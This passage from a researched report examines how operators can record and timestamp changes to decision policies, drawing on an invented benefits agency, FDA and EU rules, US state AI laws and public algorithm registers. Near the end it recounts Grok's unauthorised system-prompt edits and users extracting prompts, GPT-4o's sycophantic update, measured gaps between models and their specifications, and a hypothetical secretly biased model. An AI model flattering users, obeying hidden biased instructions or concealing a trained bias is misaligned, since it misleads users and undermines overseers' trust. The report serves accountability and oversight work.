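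The redesign doesn't prove that every application on the secret list came from a real applicant. An insider could add invented entries and give any winning place to a friend. The commitment makes this harder because it fixes each entry's details before the draw, but the insider could still enter the friend hundreds of times under slightly different details. If each entry had a 1 percent chance, 459 entries would give the friend about a 99 percent chance of winning at least once. Leaving out real applicants is easier to detect, because the department could give each applicant proof that their entry is on the committed list, and anyone without that proof could complain.

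### What has changed since 2012

The most important recent change to the diversity visa lottery is that, since 10 April 2026, most entrants have had to supply passport details and a scan to enter. The State Department says it found about 2.5 million fraudulent entries for the 2025 programme alone, according to National Law Review's *State Department Final Rule Reinstates Passport Requirement for Diversity Visa Lottery Entries* (2026). Many such entries come from outsiders who enter people without their consent and then demand money. A court had struck down a similar rule from 2019 because the government skipped the required public comment period, according to Business Standard's *Green Card lottery returns with stricter passport rules, Indians ineligible* (2026).

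Passport numbers could also help limit fake entries added by insiders. The department could prove, without revealing the list, that no two entries share a passport number, which would limit a favoured friend to one entry per passport. The new rule doesn't require this proof.

Entrants still can't check the draw. They can look up only their own result, using a confirmation number, surname and date of birth, according to National Law Review's *Diversity Visa Lottery Selection Opens on March 11, 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has changed the drawing software since the 2011 failure.

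There may be no draw for the 2027 programme. The department never opened registration, and on 14 October 2026 a federal court ordered it to do so by 1 November. An appeals court suspended that order on 29 October because the law firm that had sued was probably not among those the statute protects. Rahman (2026) reported in *Green Card Update* that the judges said they did not endorse the department's failure to open registration, and described it as "effectively canceling" the programme. On 1 November a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wants to enter the lottery himself filed a new lawsuit to force the department to open registration. Commitments and public seeds can't help here, because they show only whether a draw was fair once an operator holds one.

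## Changing a policy on the record

An operator can change a committed policy by logging a commitment to the new version. The two commitments show that the policy changed, but not what changed, why, or whom the change affects. The operator has to explain that in a change record, a dated entry that it logs with the new commitment before the new version takes effect.

### What a change record contains

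| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Old and new versions, with their commitments | Which policy replaces which? |
| Exact difference | What changed, and did anything else change? |
| Date decided | What could the operator have known when it chose? |
| Date effective | Which cases does the new version cover? |
| Reason | What problem is the change meant to solve? |
| Evidence considered | What did the decision-makers rely on, and how strong was it? |
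| Authority | Who approved the change, and under what power? |
| Expected effect on subjects | How many people will get a different outcome, and which people? |
| Pending cases | Which version applies to people who are already waiting? |

Programmers can see exactly what changed between two versions of a policy by using a standard tool that compares files line by line. An overseer who has both versions can run the same tool instead of relying on the operator's account. The tool is little help with a retrained model, because almost every weight changes. In that case, the operator should run both models on the same past cases and count the people whose outcomes change in each direction, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total.

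An overseer has to trust the operator for the date decided, because the timestamp on the new commitment shows only that the new version was complete by the time stamped. The field is still useful because the overseer can compare it with the dates of the evidence. If the operator decided in February and cites a study from May, the study wasn't the reason for the change.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that the tools developers use to track their models often don't record who approved a change, on what conditions and why. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model and settings were in use that day and who authorised any urgent fixes, but these details are often scattered across configuration files, software logs and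 emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and waivers in the same tamper-evident sequence as the technical changes.

The US government already requires something similar from companies that sell it cloud computing. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies these services, sets the rules in *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Each notice of a change must include the reason for it, its effect on customers, a copy of the impact analysis, and the approver's name and title. But the notice needs only a short description of the change, and providers have to keep past notices available for only 12 months, while a benefits claimant might appeal long after that.

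FedRAMP also exempts routine changes, such as tuning performance settings, from notice. Adding another model to an approved AI service normally requires notice only afterwards, within 10 business days. These categories make sense for cloud security but would suit a decision policy badly. An engineer could easily consider lowering a threshold routine, because it is a one-line edit. Even if the change did require notice within 10 business days, the invented agency would score about 1,500 claims before the notice was due. An operator should classify a change by how many outcomes it alters.

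### The invented agency's record

Suppose now that most claims get low scores, instead of being spread evenly across the range as in earlier examples. In a year, 1,200 of the 40,000 claims score 0.70 or more, and another 700 score at least 0.65 but less than 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would raise flagged claims from 1,200 to 1,900. After policy number 7 has been in force for a year, the agency decides to make this change. It is willing to publish the threshold, because a cheat who can't see the model can do little with the number.

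| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Claims investigation policy, number 7 (commitment 9f2c…41be), replaced by number 8 (commitment 5d71…e09a) |
| Exact difference | Threshold changes from 0.70 to 0.65. In the manifest, the version number, dates and previous commitment also change. Everything else stays the same |
| Decided | 20 February; new commitment timestamped 24 February |
| Effective | For claims received from 1 April |
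| Reason | The agency believes it is missing overpayments just below the threshold |
| Evidence | Random checks of 7 claims scoring from 0.65 up to 0.70 found 3 overpayments. Investigations of the 1,200 claims scoring 0.70 or more found 540 |
| Authority | Director of Compliance, under section 12 of the Benefits Act |
| Expected effect | About 700 more claims flagged each year. If the random checks are typical, about 400 of those claimants will have been paid correctly |
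| Pending cases | Claims received before 1 April stay under number 7, even if the agency scores them later. The agency will not rescore old claims |
| Expiry | After twelve months the threshold returns to 0.70, unless the agency publishes the results and renews number 8 |

The record shows a weakness in the agency's case, because seven random checks are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of these claims with an overpayment runs from about 10 to 82 percent. The lower threshold might catch overpayments almost as efficiently as the old one, or it might mostly bother honest people. The expiry date is useful because a year of investigations will give a much better estimate.

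The agency assigns each claim to a policy by the date it received the claim. If it used the date of scoring, an official who wanted someone investigated could hold back that person's file until April. The claimant who scored 0.67 under policy number 7 therefore keeps her result. If she makes a new claim after 1 April and gets the same score, the agency will investigate it.

### Separating the new rule from a rise in suspicious claims

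Suppose the agency flags 2,280 of the 40,000 claims it receives in the first twelve months of the new policy, compared with 1,200 in the twelve months before. A minister blames a wave of fraud, and a claimants' group blames the lower threshold. The change record shows that the scoring model stayed the same, so an overseer can apply both thresholds to both years' claims.

| | Flagged at 0.70 | Flagged at 0.65 |
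|---|---|---|
| Claims from the year before | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Claims from the year after | 1,440 | 2,280 |

The agency flagged 1,080 more claims than before. If only the threshold had changed, the increase would have been 700. If only the claims had changed, it would have been 240. The remaining 140 needed both changes, because they come from an increase in claims scoring between 0.65 and 0.70, which would not have been flagged under the old threshold. Even if the overseer attributes all 140 to the change in claims, that change accounts for only 380 of the additional 1,080.

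High-scoring claims did rise by 20 percent, but that doesn't show that fraud rose by 20 percent. Claimants may have filled in a redesigned form differently, or more of them may have irregular incomes that the model treats as suspicious. To find out, the overseer would have to look at the results of the investigations and random checks.

### Rules with dates in the code

OpenFisca, free software for writing tax and benefit rules as code, includes effective dates in the rules. Each parameter, such as a tax rate, lists its values with their start dates. OpenFisca's *Legislation evolutions* gives the example of a salary tax of 20 percent from January 2015, 25 percent from January 2016 and 30 percent from January 2017, with a link to the law behind each rate. A calculation for April 2016 uses 25 percent whenever somebody runs it. If the calculation method changes, programmers add a new formula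 with its start date and leave the old one in place. PolicyEngine's *Writing parameters* describes the same kind of dated history for PolicyEngine's parameter values.

The invented agency could keep both thresholds in one file, with 0.70 starting on 1 February of the first year and 0.65 on 1 April of the second. The program would apply the threshold in force on the date each claim was received. Pending claims would then get the right threshold automatically, and an overseer could rerun an old claim without finding the old version of the program.

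A change record is still necessary when values are dated. OpenFisca's *Legislation parameters* lists a parameter's description and legal reference as optional. The latest value also stays in force until somebody adds another, so the 30 percent rate from 2017 still applies in a calculation for 2022. That is correct if the law hasn't changed, but the file would look the same if a programmer had forgotten to update it.

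A correctly dated rule can still be wrong. OpenFisca's documentation illustrates dated formulas with a tax that, starting in 2017, exempts the first 1,000 of a person's salary. The sample code subtracts 1,000 from the salary and then takes the smaller of the result and zero, when it should take the larger. At the 30 percent rate, someone who earned 3,000 would owe nothing instead of 600, and someone who earned 500 would get 150 back. A change record should include a few worked cases with their old and new results, because calculating the tax on 3,000 by hand would have exposed this mistake.

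### Correcting past decisions

Suppose the agency discovers in June that two districts' figures have been swapped in its table of average rents since April. If a programmer corrected the April entries, the program would give the right answer for any claim since then, but it would no longer reproduce the agency's original decisions. A claimant wrongly investigated in May would find no trace of the error.

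The agency therefore needs two dates for each value, the date it should have taken effect and the date the agency recorded it. Git, the system most programmers use to track edits, keeps earlier versions of a file. But Git takes its dates from the user's computer and lets the user set them, so the agency still needs an outside timestamp. The agency should keep the faulty table under its original commitment and log the corrected table as a new version.

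The change record for a correction should also state the period affected, how many decisions were wrong, and what the agency will do about each. If the agency committed to every claim's inputs, it can rerun all the claims since April with both tables. Suppose 60 claimants faced an investigation only because of the error, and another 25 avoided one because of it. The agency should cancel any of the 60 investigations that are still open, repay any money it withheld, and tell the claimants what went wrong. It should generally not investigate the other 25, because the agency made the mistake. New receipts should refer to the old ones without replacing them, so that a claimant can show what the agency first decided.

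### Emergency fixes

If the faulty table had flagged every claim in a district in one morning, the agency would have had to act before completing a full record. FedRAMP normally requires a company to give notice of its plans at least 30 business days before a major change, and again at least 10 business days before. In an emergency, the company can make the change first, but it must then notify everyone concerned, supply all the usual information and complete an appropriate assessment. The emergency rule doesn't set a deadline for these steps, so a company could put them off for months.

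A benefits agency should have a short deadline for completing the record of a policy fix. It could log the new commitment and a one-line explanation before using the fix to decide any claim, then complete the record within five working days. If it missed the deadline, the fix would lapse, and an official would have to review by hand every decision that relied on it.

The rules should also limit what counts as an emergency fix. Pausing investigations or returning to an earlier committed version is fairly safe, so the agency could let the official on duty do either. An urgent change that exposes more people to investigation should need a second official's approval. The overseer should count emergency fixes, because an agency that declares fifteen emergencies a year is probably using them to avoid the normal procedure.

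### Secret criteria

If the agency had a good reason to keep its threshold secret, it could still publish the date of the change, who approved it, the two commitments, and the expected number of additional investigations. It would deposit the full record with the overseer the same day. People would learn that the agency expected to flag 1,900 claims a year instead of 1,200, but they couldn't work out the threshold from those totals without knowing how the scores were distributed.

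The agency can also show which part of the policy changed. It publishes the manifest but lists each sensitive file by a separate commitment, and reuses the old commitment for any file it hasn't altered. Outsiders can then see that only the threshold entry is different. (If the agency made a fresh commitment to every file, all the entries would look new.)

Agencies may be tempted to seal more than they need to. The overseer should confirm that each sealed field has a legal ground for secrecy and that the public reason matches the sealed one. Each sealed field should also have an opening date, which the agency can postpone only with the overseer's agreement.

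### Changes approved in advance

A full review before every change would be impractical for software that needs frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes when it applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

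- a description of each change the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, provided it follows the protocol, the updated device passes the tests, and it documents the change. The FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and the agency may then seize the device or seek an injunction. The plan has its own version number, which appears in the authorisation letter. A manufacturer that wants to amend the plan should submit a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a copy with them marked.

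FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster if accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes it 20 percent faster and finds its accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's, so it can release the update. Later the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer needs to submit a new application.

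At least one manufacturer has updated a product in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on test data from patients whose records weren't used in training. The protocol also required comparing it with the previous version for different groups of patients before release. These plans are optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, or about 17 percent.

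The invented agency could commit to a similar plan. Each April, it might be allowed to lower its threshold by up to 0.05 if it had randomly checked at least 100 of the claims it would newly flag and found overpayments in at least 40 percent of them. The change to 0.65 would fail this test because the agency had only seven checks.

Such a plan needs an independent approver, because an agency that approved its own plan could give itself so much freedom that the plan restricted nothing. The FDA, for example, can refuse a manufacturer's plan and authorise the device without it. Every change made under the plan should also get its own change record, so that claimants know which version applied to them.

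### Small changes that add up

Suppose the law requires public consultation on any change that raises the number of flagged claims by more than 15 percent. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 would raise the number by 58 percent, but the agency could avoid consultation by making the same change in five steps, each below the limit. The next table shows these steps, assuming that the 700 claims are spread evenly between the two thresholds.

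| Threshold | Claims flagged | Increase from the previous version | Increase from policy number 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1,340 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.68 | 1,480 | 10.4% | 23.3% |
| 0.67 | 1,620 | 9.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.66 | 1,760 | 8.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.65 | 1,900 | 8.0% | 58.3% |

No single step exceeds 15 percent. But if the agency must compare each version with policy number 7, the second step triggers the consultation.

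Medical device rules use a fixed comparison of this kind. An archived FDA page explains that a manufacturer may make several changes without a new application, but each time it should compare the changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared. *AGG's FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary of later guidance, adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together. A fixed comparison also applies when an existing device has a change plan. If a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles the existing one, FDA requires a comparison with the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan.

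A benefits agency should likewise report the effect of each policy change relative to both the previous version and the last fully reviewed version. Only another full review should change the second baseline.

### Writing for the people affected

Few claimants would understand what a move from 0.70 to 0.65 means for them. The public version of a change record should therefore begin with a plain statement of who is affected and how, and put the exact difference underneath. The invented agency might write:

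> We will check more of the benefit claims we receive on or after 1 April. We expect to check about 48 in every 1,000, up from about 30 now. If we receive your claim before then, nothing changes for you. If we check your claim, an inspector will ask you for documents, and we will keep paying you during the check. Many of the people we check will have done nothing wrong. We are lowering the investigation threshold from 0.70 to 0.65. All other parts of the policy stay the same.

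Evidence on privacy policies and terms of service, which companies often change, suggests that few claimants would see this if it were only published on a website. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages (2022)* found that 73 percent of the policies it examined from 2021 mentioned how the company might change them. Of these, 34 percent promised to announce changes in the policy itself, 37 percent on the website, and only 22 percent (about one in six of all the 2021 policies examined) by contacting users personally.

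People also tend not to read the original terms. *Demystifying Legalese (2024)* cites a finding that only 22 percent of users say they have read privacy policies thoroughly, and people may well overstate how much they read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), observed behaviour directly by asking 543 people to join a fictitious social network, and 74 percent skipped the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent missed this and another alarming clause. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms (2026)* suggests that people probably leave updates unread too.

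Shorter notices in a more prominent place can help. *Bolder is Better (2021)* tested brief privacy notices in an app by later asking participants to recall them, and concluded that such notices can raise awareness if people can easily see them. The invented agency could put the first two paragraphs of its notice at the top of the claim form, where people will see them before they apply.

People can notice a policy change without understanding it, and their own reports are a poor guide to whether they understand. Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, showed people short summaries of clauses from online terms. Most participants said they understood them, but the survey measured only how understandable they found the summaries. *Digital Contact Tracing (2025)* describes a stricter test, in which researchers gave 30 people an explanation of how a COVID-19 app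 traced contacts and protected privacy, then asked them five questions about it. Only 21 answered three or more correctly, and only 7 answered all five correctly. The researchers then rewrote the explanation as a bulleted list and tested it on another 30 people.

Benefits claimants may read a notice more carefully than people signing up for an app, because money is at stake. The agency can find out cheaply by testing a draft on 30 claimants before publishing it. It might ask them whether the new rule applies to a claim that arrived in March, and whether payments stop while the agency checks a claim. If a third of them get either answer wrong, the agency should rewrite the notice and test it again.

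## What laws and AI developers now record about changes

No law yet requires a change record as complete as the invented agency's, and the records that AI companies publish voluntarily also have gaps. To find the gaps, it helps to ask what the operator has to record and when, who can see the record, and whether an outsider could detect a backdated entry. Detecting one usually depends on whether anyone outside the organisation got a copy of the record at the time.

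### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide on jobs, school places, asylum claims and public benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The record-keeping described below is not compulsory for high-risk systems until those dates.

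The main record is the technical documentation, which a system's provider, usually the organisation that developed it, must write before the system goes into use and then keep up to date. This documentation is close to a change record because it includes the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the provider's changes over the system's lifetime, any changes it planned in advance, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, providers must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. They must also keep records of any changes approved by a notified body, an organisation that officially assesses such systems.

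The public has no right to read this documentation. The amended text from the Council of the EU (2026) describes it as information for national authorities and notified bodies, and lets smaller companies use a simplified form. A public database will list most high-risk systems, but with only a short description of what each one is for and how it works.

If the invented agency were in the EU and had developed its own scoring system, it would probably have to record the change from 0.70 to 0.65 in its technical documentation. A claimant couldn't read that entry, and an authority couldn't be sure when the agency wrote it. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, so the documentation may stay in their files until an authority asks for it. An agency that forgot to record a change in April could write the entry the following March and date it April. The Act doesn't require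 a timestamp or a copy held outside the agency that would reveal the false date.

A provider that makes a "substantial modification" has to repeat the compliance assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose can count. Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand, an approach similar to the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

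The legal test is whether an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or purpose. The number of people who get a different outcome is not decisive, so the agency could flag 700 more claims a year and might not need a new assessment. Using a system for a new purpose is more likely to bring extra duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, warns that a system designed for low-risk work can become high-risk when somebody repurposes it. An agency might do this by using an office chatbot to sort benefit claims.

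The EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. But operators hold the logs themselves, in some cases for as little as six months. The Act has no general rule that a log must name the policy version behind each decision, or that outsiders must be able to tell whether the operator has edited the log.

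If a system is already in use when the rules start, the Act generally exempts it until its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities eventually have to comply anyway. Providers of exempt systems can therefore benefit from having no clear record of a change, and the Act doesn't yet require them to keep one.

### Terms of service under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services that carry other people's content to explain in their terms how they moderate it, including any use of automated decisions. Online platforms must also describe the main factors their recommendation systems use. Services must tell users about any significant change to their terms, but the DSA doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline. A 2019 EU regulation required platforms to give businesses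 that sell through them at least 15 days' notice of most changes to their terms, and changes made without proper notice were void.

Terms of service are much vaguer than a decision policy, so a platform whose terms mention "relevance" and "recency" could halve the weight it gives to recency without changing its terms.

The terms of online services have an unusually good change history. The European Commission runs a public database of the terms of several hundred services. Its software, from the free-software project Open Terms Archive, visits the services' websites, saves their terms and shows what changed between versions. Because the platforms don't make this record themselves, a platform that claimed to have changed its terms in January would have to explain why the software still found the old text in February. The record can only place a change between two visits, so its dates are less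 precise when visits are less frequent. A platform could also show the software a different page from the one users see, though copies saved by users would expose that.

Regulators can demand internal records of changes that never appear in a platform's terms. In January 2025, while investigating the social network X, the European Commission ordered it to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms for the rest of that year. The order couldn't recover records that X had never made, and the public didn't see the documents.

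### Safety frameworks in California and New York

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. People apply these frameworks, so the frameworks aren't decision policies in the sense used here, but they are a useful comparison because a developer judges its own models by rules it can rewrite.

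California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) requires these companies to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes to announce.

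A developer could use the 30 days to backdate a revision. Suppose it releases a model on 10 June in breach of its framework. On 9 July it publishes a revised framework that would have allowed the release, and says that it adopted the revision on 9 June. SB 53 requires the developer to give a reason for the revision, but not evidence of when it was adopted. Heron and Lie found signs that companies backdated stock options even when they reported the grants after much shorter delays.

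Other parts of the statute make the trick harder. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, and a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework. If the report of 10 June describes an assessment under the old rules, it will contradict the developer's account in July. The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But models that a developer uses only internally don't need a transparency report. For those, the developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months.

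A developer may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This section of the code does not require the developer to leave the old framework online, so anyone comparing the two versions may need a saved copy.

A truthful, timely record can still leave doubts about a change. On 14 May 2025, before SB 53 became law, the AI company Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the next security level in its framework had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that level. Anthropic noted the change in the framework's public change log, and critics cited the log in their objections. The new rule came before the release, but the company already knew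 which model it was about to judge, which is the same problem as choosing a threshold after reading the claims.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor first signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rule on changes to frameworks, as given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalties expressly cover a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the date of a revision matters more because it can determine whether the developer broke the rules.

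The state will hold some better-dated records. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). They must renew their registration statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The office will know when each report arrived, but the reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028 the public will get an annual summary of anonymous, combined figures.

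National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027 and, according to Infobae, includes independent compliance audits. An auditor who kept a dated copy of the framework could close much of the 30-day gap.

Congress could still override these state laws. It had not done so by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

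### Government registers of algorithms

Public registers are closer to the invented agency's situation because they list the tools officials use to make decisions about people. The UK, Canada and the Netherlands each have one, but entries usually describe a tool's purpose, data and safeguards in general terms. An agency could lower its threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 without making its entry inaccurate.

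The UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had 33 records in January 2025, although the number has grown since. The records appear on the government's main website, which shows dated notes for changes that editors mark as major. The site normally displays only the current text, so a reader who wants the earlier wording has to rely on a web archive having saved it.

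Canada requires more. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, publish the results, and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. If a department uses proprietary software, it must obtain and keep every released version. An official reviewing an old decision may therefore be able to find the program that made it, which most of the other rules in this section don't ensure. The public can see only the assessments, and departments had published a few dozen of them by late 2025. In November of that year, the government launched a broader register with more than 400 AI systems. Many of these don't make decisions about people, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how many assessments are missing. It is unclear how consistently departments leave old assessments online.

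The Netherlands opened its register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of risk scores. The register has grown to more than 1,000 entries, but participation has been largely voluntary. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5 percent of them in the register. Anyone can download the whole register, so a journalist could save a copy each month and compare them. Each entry shows when officials last changed it, but officials control the system that supplies the date.

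### Grok's system prompts

AI companies have published some of their instructions to chatbots, though no law requires it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started doing so after two embarrassing changes to its system prompts.

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users got the chatbot to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. On 14 May 2025 somebody altered the prompt for Grok's account on X, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that the person had bypassed its review process. It then put its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and promised to keep them up to date. (A summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI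 risks, dates the first incident to February 2024, a year too early.)

A third incident tested the new arrangement on 8 July 2025, when Grok's account posted a stream of antisemitic remarks. Reporters who checked GitHub found that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. But xAI blamed the incident on an update to other code that ran before the bot answered. It said this code had given Grok outdated instructions for about sixteen hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

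On xAI's account, the published file was only part of the bundle, so a reader could have known the whole main prompt and still missed the text that caused the damage. Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research institute GovAI, classifies the July incident as another unauthorised change to the system prompt. He notes that the risk framework xAI issued that August described no measures to prevent such changes.

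GitHub offers some protection against changes to old records. Each saved change in a Git project includes a hash of the one before it, so if xAI altered an old entry, anyone with an earlier copy could prove it. But the copy wouldn't show when Grok began using a prompt, because a company can use new instructions for a week before posting them and give the entry any date.

### Anthropic's prompt notes

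Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, with dated notes of later changes. The Future of Life Institute compared AI companies' practices in mid-2025 and again around the end of that year. Between the two comparisons, the number of system prompt updates it counted for Claude Opus 4 rose from one to three, so a model's instructions can change while its name stays the same. The institute found no published system prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

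Anthropic's notes don't cover businesses that connect to Claude directly and write their own prompts. They have also left out some of the text used in ordinary users' chats. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison compared the published prompt for Claude 4 with text that users had extracted from the model, and found that the published version lacked long instructions for tools such as web search.

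Coaxing a model to repeat its instructions is a rough test, because the model may misquote them or make them up. But if several people independently extract the same long passage, it is probably genuine. A match between the extracted text and the published prompt is therefore decent evidence that the prompt was used in one chat on one day, though it can't show that every user gets the same prompt.

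### X's ranking code

Twitter, now X, published much of its code for recommending posts in March 2023. Readers soon noticed labels that recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used these labels only for statistics, and it removed them from the public code. Outsiders could see the deletion, but they could not check the explanation or whether the company had also removed the labels from the program it was running.

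The release left out the training data and the trained models' weights, so nobody could reproduce a real user's feed from it. X rarely updated the public code, although engineers presumably kept changing the live system. In January 2026 it published a replacement built around a model related to Grok, and Musk promised a new release with notes every four weeks. Even if X kept that schedule, it could change the ranking many times between releases. Neither release comes with an automatic check like the one in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

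### Published specifications for AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI issued its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It dates each version, keeps earlier versions online and records the edits on GitHub, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. Anthropic published a set of principles for Claude in 2023 and replaced them in January 2026 with a much longer document it calls a constitution. Anthropic describes the constitution as a work in progress and says it does not cover some specialised models.

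These documents are hard to connect to the models. A threshold of 0.65 takes effect as soon as the program reads it, but a sentence in a specification may influence a model months later through training, or have no noticeable effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully match its Model Spec. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although flattering users was against the Model Spec then in force. An outsider reading only the specification's change history would have seen no sign of the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

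In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested for such mismatches more systematically, comparing 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published guidelines. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Other language models wrote the test questions and judged the answers, so part of each gap may come from the judges. But the results give little reason to assume that a model follows its developer's document.

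European regulators get somewhat more information than the public. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how each model should operate, including its system prompt and the topics it should refuse to discuss. Chan thinks signatories may also have to document how well a model follows its specification, but only where the behaviour relates to a large-scale risk such as harmful manipulation. The code's list of such risks doesn't include, for instance, a failure to obey the law.

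### GovAI's proposals

Chan proposes that developers publish evidence of whether their models follow their specifications. The report on each new model would give test results for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there are none. He finds gaps in current reporting. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but has no clear test of whether it stops to ask for approval when it should.

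After release, developers would keep measuring and publishing the results. They would also maintain a list of serious violations, explaining how they investigated each one, what they did about it and what they changed to prevent another.

Chan also wants developers to describe the procedures behind these results. They might name an employee responsible for compliance, say whether staff can report serious violations to outsiders, and explain how they prevent unauthorised changes to system prompts. Chan also suggests that secure hardware could sign an attestation that the prompt in use matches the published one, which would address the doubts about Grok but might slow the system down. The attestation would have to cover everything that adds text to the prompt, since according to xAI the trouble in July 2025 came from code outside the main file.

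Chan acknowledges several limits to his proposals. Outsiders may be unable to check whether a developer follows the procedures it describes. A score of 98 percent may not be meaningfully better than 95 percent, and two companies' scores may not be comparable even for the same behaviour. Developers might also write specifications so vague that their models could hardly violate them. A developer that had secretly trained a model to favour somebody would be very unlikely to disclose that in the specification.

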